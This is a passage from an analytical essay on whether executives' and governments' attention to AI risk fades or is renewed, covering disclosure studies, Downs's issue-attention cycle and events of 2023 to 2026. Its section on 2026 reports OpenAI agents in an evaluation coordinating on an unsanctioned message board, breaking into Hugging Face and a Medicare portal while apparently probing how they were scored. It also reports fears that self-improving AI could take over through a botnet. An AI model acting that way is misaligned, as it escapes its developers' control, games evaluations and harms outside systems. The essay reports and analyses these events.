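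They tested the model's labels against 474 passages that a person had also labeled. The model found 97 percent of the passages that described an AI risk, and 82 percent of those it labeled as risks were correct, so it overcounted risk passages by about 18 percent. An error of that size affects the exact level in a given year but cannot produce a fifteenfold rise. But only one person labeled the passages, and where that person's label differed from the model's, the researchers reviewed the passage and chose the label they thought right, which could favor the model. The test passages also all came from large companies' reports of 2023 and 2024. Jaworski and Sutton give no such error rates for the grades, which they call approximate, so the line between moderate and substantive is the least certain part of their results.

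They offer four possible reasons for the vagueness. Annual reports may favor cautious language about any new risk. Companies may not yet have the expertise or internal data to be specific. They may mainly want to show regulators and investors that they are aware of AI. Or they may be deliberately vague because details could invite lawsuits or alarm shareholders. If inexperience were the main reason, disclosures should have become more detailed as companies learned, but the share that were substantive stayed at about one in ten from 2023 to 2025. This does not quite rule out inexperience, because hundreds of reports mentioned AI risk for the first time in those years, and vague disclosures from these newcomers could have hidden improvement at other companies.

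Some of the best evidence that AI risk disclosures reflect lawyers' work more than leaders' worry comes from smaller companies. On AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller and growing companies, 30 percent of the 2025 reports described AI in use, but only 6 percent named it as a risk. Among the hundred largest companies on the main market, the figures were 80 and 69 percent. AIM companies must also describe their principal risks, but they do not have to follow the UK's corporate governance code, and few can afford large legal and compliance departments. Their leaders may well worry about AI as much as anyone but have no staff assigned to write about it in the report. The AIM figures are less reliable, since the main data supplier covered only about 28 percent of AIM companies.

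Jaworski and Sutton also collected 339 reports from the first months of 2026, and 66 percent of them mentioned AI risk. Companies that report early in the year may differ from the others, so this figure will change, but there is no sign of a decline so far.

### Do companies disclose the harms that happen?

Allmendinger and colleagues judged companies' disclosures by comparing them with actual AI incidents. They used three public databases to gather 9,001 incidents in which AI caused or contributed to harm. They then sorted both the incidents and the AI passages in companies' risk factors into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company that had supplied or used the system had filed both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

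In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing. Alphabet had one incident of each kind in November 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings covered. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet's risk factors did not mention that kind of harm before or after the incident.

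Whether companies disclosed a risk depended heavily on who was harmed. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, false answers and security flaws, but for 2 percent of harms to society, including disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. The gap also appears within a single company, so it does not come from comparing different companies. Alphabet's filings had already covered 66 percent of its system failures when they happened, but none of its harms to society.

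These results bear on a dispute about what companies should disclose. The American standard, which scholars call financial materiality, considers only investors. Its defenders argue that harm to other people eventually hurts the company through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, and so appears in its filings anyway. Under impact materiality, a company would also report risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. European sustainability rules require both, though none of their ten topics specifically addresses AI.

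Allmendinger and colleagues see the 2 percent figure as evidence that financial materiality is not enough as a standard for disclosure. People can complain or sue if an algorithm rejects them for a job or leaks their private data, and companies do disclose some of these risks. But damage to public debate has no particular victim who can sue, so it may never cost a company money. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers observed only disclosures, so they cannot tell whether companies ignored a financial risk or correctly judged that there was none. In either case, counts of risk factors measure threats to companies rather than to society.

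Companies also rarely rewrote their risk factors after an incident. In 845 cases, a company disclosed the type of risk both before the incident and in its next filing. Companies left the passage unchanged in 45 percent of these cases, and in another 44 percent they made changes that added nothing about the risk. Only 23 of all 1,901 incidents led a company to revise the text to mention the technology, product or harm involved. If leaders' fears shaped the wording, companies should have changed it more often after an actual failure. But a general warning may still be accurate after an incident, and one chatbot mistake matters very little to a company of Alphabet's size.

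In 2022, companies had not disclosed the type of risk involved in 68 percent of incidents. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 26 percent. Listing more kinds of risk would by itself explain part of the decline. Research on cybersecurity suggests that such lists can become less informative as they grow. Companies' warnings about security risks were associated with later breaches until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. But disclosure of harms to society barely improved, as companies failed to disclose 99 percent of them before 2024 and 96 percent afterwards.

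The method counts a general sentence about inaccurate AI as disclosure of a particular inaccurate answer, which is lenient toward companies. Just five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 percent of the matched incidents, and OpenAI does not appear because it did not file with the SEC. Language models did most of the sorting, but they agreed closely with a person on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

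### The risks companies name and the ones they leave out

The studies differ on which risk companies name most. In the 50 companies whose filings Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read by hand, legal risk came first and competitive risk second. The ten largest technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risk and 11 on competitive risk, while 20 companies chosen at random averaged 8 and 6. Reputation came last in both groups. The Conference Board found that reputation came first, named by 38 percent of S&P 500 companies, while 20 percent named cybersecurity. In the British reports of 2025, competition came first at 27 percent, followed by cybersecurity at 26 percent and operational failures at 24 percent.

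Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies label risks. The Conference Board counts a failed AI project, a chatbot's rude answer or a privacy breach as a reputational risk if the company warns that it could damage its name. Another researcher might classify the same warnings as operational or legal risks. The exact ranking therefore means little. But every study found that companies write mainly about lawsuits and regulation, competition, security, and AI that does not work properly.

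Executives rank these risks somewhat differently in surveys. The Conference Board found that 58 percent of 130 executives, most of them at US public companies, named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company, while 27 percent named legal liability. Chief executives in KPMG's larger survey also ranked cybersecurity first. The hand-read 10-Ks focus on the law, as one would expect, since lawyers draft them. Surveys and filings may be converging, since cybersecurity was the most common AI risk in the British reports from early 2026, at 53 percent.

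Some risks hardly appear at all. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing in their 50 filings about dangerous AI capabilities, interactions among many AI systems, job losses or AI's effect on the environment. Jaworski and Sutton found risks related to jobs and skills in 8.5 percent of the British reports of 2025, up from almost none in 2020, but their ten categories of risk did not include loss of control. When they had the model label 100 risk passages without preset categories, all the themes it produced fit within those ten.

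Companies rarely use even the vocabulary of advanced AI in their filings. The Motley Fool searched SEC filings from January 2023 to October 2026 for terms such as AGI and superintelligence and found only 29 companies that used them when discussing their own business. Of these, 14 described such AI as an opportunity and six as a risk. Meta was the only company in the S&P 500 or Nasdaq-100 to use these terms in its 2026 annual report. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that a story about a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings.

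The filings still fit the competition view best, because companies write so much about rivals, but they fit the capability view nearly as well. AI-written phishing, deepfakes and faster fraud all require capable models, and the share of British reports mentioning deepfakes or AI misinformation rose from 0.1 percent in 2020 to 10.4 percent in 2025. The filings support the interface view less. Companies do warn of invented facts and embarrassing answers, which any chatbot user could have seen, but they did not do so in large numbers until a year after ChatGPT came out.

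The missing risks are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that expert warnings caused the worry, since a risk factor is a poor place to discuss extinction. The 26 percent figure is for 2024, too late to separate the warnings from the other causes, though the companies that name AI only as a risk might seem to support this view because many of them had little AI of their own to worry about. A better test would use filing dates in 2023. Most companies had filed their 10-Ks by March, but those whose financial years end in the spring filed in the summer, after the warnings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have put their search tool online, and anyone could use it to check whether the summer filers were more worried than similar companies that had filed a few months earlier.

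## The view that attention raised by demos fades

The fading view holds that company leaders noticed AI risk because of a demo, a display or trial that lets a non-specialist see what a system can do. A demo impresses people most the first time, so their attention should drop afterwards even if the danger remains. Polls and filings show that concern about AI rose steeply after 2022 and has stayed high, but they are not good evidence that company leaders are still thinking about it.

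### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972), which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length, is the classic account of how public interest rises and falls. Downs asked how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. He argued that attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle, and that the stages have little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse.

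In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and a few experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. AI was at this stage when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the 2015 open letter appeared. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm." People become frightened but also confident that someone can fix the problem soon, partly because American politicians are under pressure to claim that every problem has a solution. In the spring of 2023, there was plenty of alarm about AI and a little of this confidence. The pause letter showed some of that confidence by asking for a halt of at least six months, a short time in which to make powerful AI safe.

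In the third stage, people gradually realize that solving the problem would take money and sacrifices from those who benefit from its cause. Downs noted that cars cause smog, but millions of people like having one. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then, people are usually becoming alarmed about a newer problem.

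The final, post-problem stage has "spasmodic recurrences of interest." Downs expected average attention to remain higher than it was before the cycle began. Organizations founded at the peak almost always survive, he argued, and the War on Poverty's Office of Economic Opportunity still existed when he was writing. His theory therefore predicts that leaders' attention to AI risk will settle between the low level of 2021 and the peak of 2023.

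Downs thought that problems that go through the cycle generally share three features to some degree, one of which is that most people do not suffer from the problem themselves. The problems he had in mind usually hurt less than 15 percent of the population. AI risk clearly met this condition in 2023, when AI had seriously harmed few people or companies. Job losses could change that, because people who have lost work to AI don't need news coverage to remind them of the problem. Thingfinder adds that the economy is a perennial concern in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem, while most other issues come and go. If people come to worry about AI mainly because of work, it may no longer be the kind of problem Downs described.

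Another feature is that the arrangements causing the harm greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI risk fits this description well. Tens of millions of Americans use chatbots, companies hope to save money with them, and the firms best placed to reduce the danger sell them.

The remaining feature is that the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. In a study guide for politics students, Simonpoli (2023) explains that this matters because much of the public consumes news as entertainment, so a problem has to compete with everything else people could be watching. AI fits this feature poorly, since films have told stories about machines that outwit their makers for decades. The view that attention fades therefore has to assume that the excitement wears off. Simonpoli also suggests that people can press for change more easily when they have a small group to blame, such as the fossil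 fuel industry. The few frontier laboratories would be an equally suitable target.

### What reaches an executive's desk

Downs was writing about the public, who can ignore a problem whenever they like. Executives have to attend to problems as part of their job, but their time is limited and their companies largely decide how they spend it. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, built a theory of company behavior on these constraints. He argued that decision-makers act on the few issues and possible responses they are focusing on, that their focus depends on their situation, and that the company's rules, resources and relationships determine which situations they face.

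To show how much situations matter, Ocasio described experiments by Robert Cialdini and colleagues on littering in public parks and parking garages. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. They littered even less after seeing one of the researchers' helpers drop litter in a clean place, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. In the same way, a director who read the extinction statement with alarm in May 2023 could spend the whole June board meeting on interest rates, because those were on the agenda and AI was not.

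Issues reach decision-makers mainly through meetings, reports, budget requests and staff evaluations. Even small details of these channels can matter. Ocasio suggested that a committee that meets in a factory will probably think more about production than one that meets at headquarters. Incentives matter too, because managers learn from them what counts as success. A chief executive whose bonus depends on sales and costs will hear about AI mostly as a way to increase sales or cut costs.

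A demo is outside all of these channels. Someone who tries a chatbot at home over a weekend may come back worried on Monday, but the worry does not appear in the quarterly report, and nobody has to answer for it at the next meeting. Ocasio's theory also allows attention to last. If a company makes AI risk a standing agenda item, directors will keep returning to it whether or not they find it interesting. Ocasio modeled how attention works but did not measure how long it lasts, and *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, was still setting out questions for research.

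### Why a demo might wear off

The simplest reason attention fades is that the novelty wears off. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who says that a dramatic event sets off an avalanche of news, which then declines as journalists move to fresher stories, unless new events hold their attention. The launch of ChatGPT was dramatic in this sense, but the launch of a second chatbot that wrote equally good letters would not have been.

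Daily use also makes a system familiar. Ocasio drew on a distinction in psychology between controlled attention, which takes effort, and automatic attention, which comes with long practice. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without thinking about it. Similarly, a manager may check a chatbot's first answers line by line but, after hundreds of them, paste them in without reading. Worry about AI may fade in the same way, but there is little evidence that the idea applies to worries as well as skills. The Annenberg survey's results for heavy users were mixed and don't settle the question.

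A demo also advertises the product. An executive who watches an AI agent do an analyst's work may think both that it could go badly wrong and that the company should buy it. A salesperson will follow up about the purchase with a price and a deadline, but often no one will follow up about the worry. Something similar happened at the Paris summit in February 2025. Many AI companies had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul the year before, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But at the event they showed off new products, and none of them presented its framework.

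### What fading would look like in data

The attention raised by each striking event could fade even if a yearly poll stays level, as Pew's has since 2023. Suppose each event adds the same amount of attention, and half of what remains disappears every six months. After a single event, a quarter would be left after one year and a sixteenth after two. But if an event happened every six months, total attention would soon swing between one and two times the amount that a single event adds. A poll taken at the same point in each swing would show no change.

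The useful evidence therefore comes from months without a major incident, a much better model or an important new law. The table compares the fading view with two alternatives: the renewal view, that new incidents and capabilities keep restoring attention, and the institutional view, that rules and board duties sustain it.

| What to measure | Fading view | Renewal view | Institutional view |
|---|---|---|---|
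| Share of AI news that concerns risk | Falls and stays low | Falls until the next event | Falls, with little effect on companies |
| Time on board agendas | Shrinks as other items crowd it out | Shrinks until the next event | Holds, because the calendar sets it |
| Risk factors in annual reports | Stay in place, unrevised | Change mainly after events | Get a yearly review whatever the news |
| Response to the next similar event | Weaker than the last | About as strong as the last | Goes through existing procedures |

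The fading and renewal views predict nearly the same decline in attention during the quiet period. They differ over what happens when that period ends, so a few slow months cannot show which view is right.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The best evidence that attention fades comes from governments. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with attendance capped at 100 people, and another summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. CSIS explains that the French government used "action" to mean adopting AI. More than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

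Negotiators also weakened the Paris declaration's language on safety. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, saw an early draft in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The final version only noted those commitments and left out the international network of AI safety institutes. The US and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security, while the US reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

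On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which the UK government (2025) called a "reset." Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been its focus from the start. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of his examples involve people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. In June, the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

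Much of this looks like Downs's third stage. Governments that had been alarmed in 2023 were now talking about the growth and investment they might lose by being cautious. But many of their leaders had changed. Labour had replaced the Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit, and Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden. Trump's officials had never promised to pursue AI safety, so they had not necessarily lost interest in it. France also had its own reason to sound optimistic, because it wanted investors.

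People were still discussing safety outside the official program. Some of the roughly 100 side events in Paris dealt with loss of human control. An international report on AI safety, which Bengio coordinated and which had more than a hundred contributors, had come out about a week earlier. Anthropic's Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity." The British institute kept working under its new name, as Downs would have expected of an organization founded at the peak of alarm.

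### Less attention, or attention to something else?

Whether attention to AI risk fell or only changed subject between the Bletchley and Paris summits depends on which risks one counts. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the Paris declaration as a move away from talk of existential threats and toward human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work. Someone who counts only loss of control would see a steep decline, while someone who counts every harm that people attribute to AI would see governments shifting from one set of risks to another, in a meeting that gave more of its time to opportunity.

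Company leaders' attention may have shifted too. The polls at Sonnenfeld's summits were about humanity's survival in 2023 and overinvestment in 2025. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that chief executives' attention faded, although the organizers probably chose the questions. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. That also suggests loss of control was getting less attention.

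News coverage of AI risk rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch, so it could later have declined. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language of AI news before and after the launch, sorting it by the kind of situation it describes. The share of language about warnings roughly tripled, and the share about risky situations rose by 87 percent. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining what might go wrong. Such vague alarm probably fades fastest, because it gives readers no specific example to remember.

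Attention to AI risk had declined at least once before. *Setting the AI Agenda* describes research by Nguyen in which 47 percent of articles centered on AI explicitly addressed risks, but mentions of risk were falling in 2020 and 2021, the end of the period studied.

The Wall Street Journal's coverage shows no comparable fall after 2022. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 of the newspaper's articles for those containing at least one term for AI and at least one for risk or uncertainty. The share of such articles rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, especially sharply after 2022.

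Because the 139 risk terms included "fear" and "crisis," the search could count a story about an AI company's shares in a nervous market. Shen sorted the articles into 18 themes by the words they used and reviewed 20 leading articles from each. In four of the themes, at most three of the 20 discussed any harm from AI. The rising share may therefore reflect the growth of AI news in general. The share of AI articles that discuss a harm would be a better test of whether attention is fading, because growth in AI news alone would not raise it.

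Shen's results are more informative about the change of subject. She matched the themes to a standard list of AI risks and followed four categories from month to month. In the category for social and environmental harm, the largest peaks of 2024 and 2025 came from stories about data centers' electricity and water use, their carbon emissions and the few permanent jobs they create. No theme matched the category for AI safety failures, which includes loss of control, so her data cannot show whether coverage of that danger rose or fell. One headline in the sample did report that a "godfather of AI" was as worried as ever about human extinction.

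The public may never have been very curious about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, even though about 60 percent of people in various polls said they worried about losing control of AI. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

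Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, and they argue for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. They think people push away reminders of death, much as Downs said some people suppress thoughts of a threatening problem. Their evidence partly supports the view that attention fades, because it shows that people can stay concerned for years while giving a subject little thought. But it also weakens the claim that interest fell, because interest was never high enough to fall much.

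Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that total mentions of AI risk in US annual reports grew by more than 950 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the share of companies with any such mention grew sevenfold. Companies that mentioned AI risk therefore did so about 50 percent more often, on average, in 2024 than in 2022. Their leaders' attention may still have faded, because lawyers can expand these passages without any director reading them.

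### How long people stayed interested in the environment

The environment, Downs's own subject, is the natural comparison. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in 1995 that media excitement after the first Earth Day, in 1970, had lasted almost a decade. By then she had watched the press go through the full cycle twice. Reporters discovered a problem, exaggerated it, found some doubters, dropped the subject and later rediscovered it. If AI follows the same timetable, the first wave of attention could last into the early 2030s and still fade. The fact that concern lasted from 2023 to late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it will continue.

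Political interest in the environment persisted even through an economic recession, according to the University of Kansas's *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession* (2015). The political scientist Robert Rohrschneider credited an "infrastructure in place" that kept interest going whatever the public mood, and regular reminders in the news, such as droughts and melting glaciers. He thought that hearing about droughts ten times over 15 or 20 years would make an ordinary citizen wonder. AI has far fewer long-established campaign groups than the environment does, but news about it arrives much faster.

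Interest in a local hazard doesn't always decline either. Pacific Standard's *In Alaska, Perceptions and Realities of Ecological Threats Diverge* describes research on beetle infestations on the Kenai Peninsula, where residents' feelings about the infestations had little to do with their severity. This supports Downs's claim that concern can change independently of the problem, but not his expectation that it will usually fall.

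An old fear can return, as the fear of nuclear war did. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the 1983 television film *The Day After* with bringing the danger back to people's attention 38 years after Hiroshima. They think it worked because many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of the destroyed cities. AI has caused no catastrophe on that scale for people to remember. These comparisons also mostly concern voters and journalists, and executives' attention may rise and fall differently because, as Ocasio argued, their companies direct so much of it.

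The main objection to the view that attention fades is that people get bored when they see the same thing repeatedly, and AI keeps changing. Downs observed that Americans' attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself, and that conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. AI systems, by contrast, have become far more capable since the public noticed them. An executive who grew bored with the ChatGPT of 2022 could find a year or two later that the same subscription included a system able to do part of his finance department's work.

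The growing gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI may also keep it in the news. Hayes argued that journalists find it hard to tell a compelling story about something everyone agrees on, and the two parties were much closer on AI in 2023 than they are now.

But change alone doesn't guarantee attention. Newspaper coverage of climate change fell and later recovered while the climate kept warming. Improvements in AI often arrive as updates to a product that people already use, and an executive who has sat through a dozen impressive launches may pay little attention to the next one. If executives are losing interest in this way, boards should discuss a new model or incident less than they discussed a comparable one a few years earlier, even while the systems become more dangerous.

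## The view that incidents and new capabilities keep renewing attention

On this view, attention keeps returning because AI, unlike smog, keeps changing. Each new ability can fail or help criminals in ways that boards had no reason to discuss before. Directors who were tired of hearing about court cases invented by AI by 2025 had probably never considered an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) breaking into another company.

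New abilities also seem to be arriving faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. They concluded in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes another METR estimate, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

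However, a faster pace does not guarantee more attention. The renewal view depends on events that people outside the field notice. These include demonstrations of startling new abilities and warning shots, which are real but limited incidents that show a larger danger is possible.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that no such event would be enough. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. 75 percent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

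The students saw the same smoke in both cases, but they stayed calm when the people around them looked calm. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only tells people about a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels foolish for walking out.

Yudkowsky expected no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. There would be signs, but people could argue about each of them, and respectable people would wait for a clearer one. Even insiders can be badly wrong about how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and they flew in 1903. If Yudkowsky was right, incidents can keep people talking about AI risk for years without their ever agreeing that it is time to act.

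### The incidents of 2026

The first big alarm of 2026 came from Anthropic's Mythos model. In April Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work, under a program called Project Glasswing. The model could find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and it alarmed governments, banks and technology firms, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The European Commission had to ask the US administration for permission before it could get access.

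Mythos helped change American policy within weeks. In January 2025 President Trump had told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, and that July his administration presented AI as a race, mainly with China, that a hands-off policy would win (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). By early May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In June Trump signed an order that revived a form of the safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. The reversal happened without an accident, which is good evidence that a new capability can renew attention. It fits the interface view poorly, because most of the officials and bankers who worried about Mythos had presumably never used it.

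An accident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot," and in August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

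Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the executives acted only after an embarrassing incident.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay shows a weakness in the renewal view, because incidents can renew attention only once people hear about them, and the company responsible is often the first to know.

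California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A lawsuit may keep executives' attention on an incident longer than news coverage does, because lawyers collect documents and question witnesses long after reporters have moved on. It also gives other developers a financial reason to study what went wrong, even if they don't fear losing control of AI.

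### The September call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He warned that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

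The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment (the tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend) could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and said Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

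Amodei had not supported a slowdown in 2023, and he still thought it would have made little sense then. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to learn from them during a slowdown. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By his own account, better models and a bad accident changed his mind about slowing down, though he had worried about AI's risks for a decade. This is a very direct statement of the renewal view from a chief executive, though he runs an AI laboratory.

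He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI.

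Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), and Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. He said progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be," because monitoring and safety work take resources. Days before Amodei published, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would support international rules on when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

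Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and some technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public.

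A company in the lead has an interest in everyone slowing down. That explains Altman's support less easily, since by Karpf's account OpenAI was losing to Anthropic. But OpenAI had just slowed its own model, and this would hurt it less if its rivals slowed theirs. Musk had a smaller interest, because Anthropic is a major customer for his company's data-center capacity. These interests don't make their worry insincere, and Amodei's proposals would also let outsiders see things that a company normally keeps secret.

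Within days, Trump also objected to the call, and his administration did not want the US to lose its edge over China. Amodei answered that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

The break-in may not have caused this burst of attention. The break-in happened in July and METR described it in August, but Berkowitz writes that the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness" in the second week of September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. An expert's warning seems to have set off the public reaction, as one would expect on the warnings view. But Coxon and Amodei could now point to a real incident, which Hinton mostly could not do in 2023.

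Yudkowsky's prediction looks half right. Alarm about advanced AI is now common and acceptable, since the heads of competing laboratories express it in public and a majority of Americans in the autumn polls thought AI was moving too fast. The order of events resembles his smoke-filled room, since one executive spoke up and others followed within hours. But his main claim was that people would be able to argue about every sign, and they still could. Amodei himself called the break-in "easy to dismiss," and neither Zuckerberg nor the president accepted that it was time to slow down. A fire alarm is also supposed to make people leave, but every frontier company kept developing AI.

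### What the companies had done by December

The first joint result came on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of checks on the companies' work, including review by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." His adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." Meta could sign even though Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, because the accord did not require one.

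The companies' response that day was mixed. OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. Altman said the company would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions," but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In a leaked draft of its prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Few companies have put such a warning in a securities document, but Anthropic still planned to raise money.

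The promise about evaluators has progressed the most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

METR published two assessments on November 5. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement shows that METR did more than endorse Anthropic's conclusions.

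The other assessment shows the limits of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the missing evidence mattered. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the argument, though otherwise they would have had to take Anthropic's.

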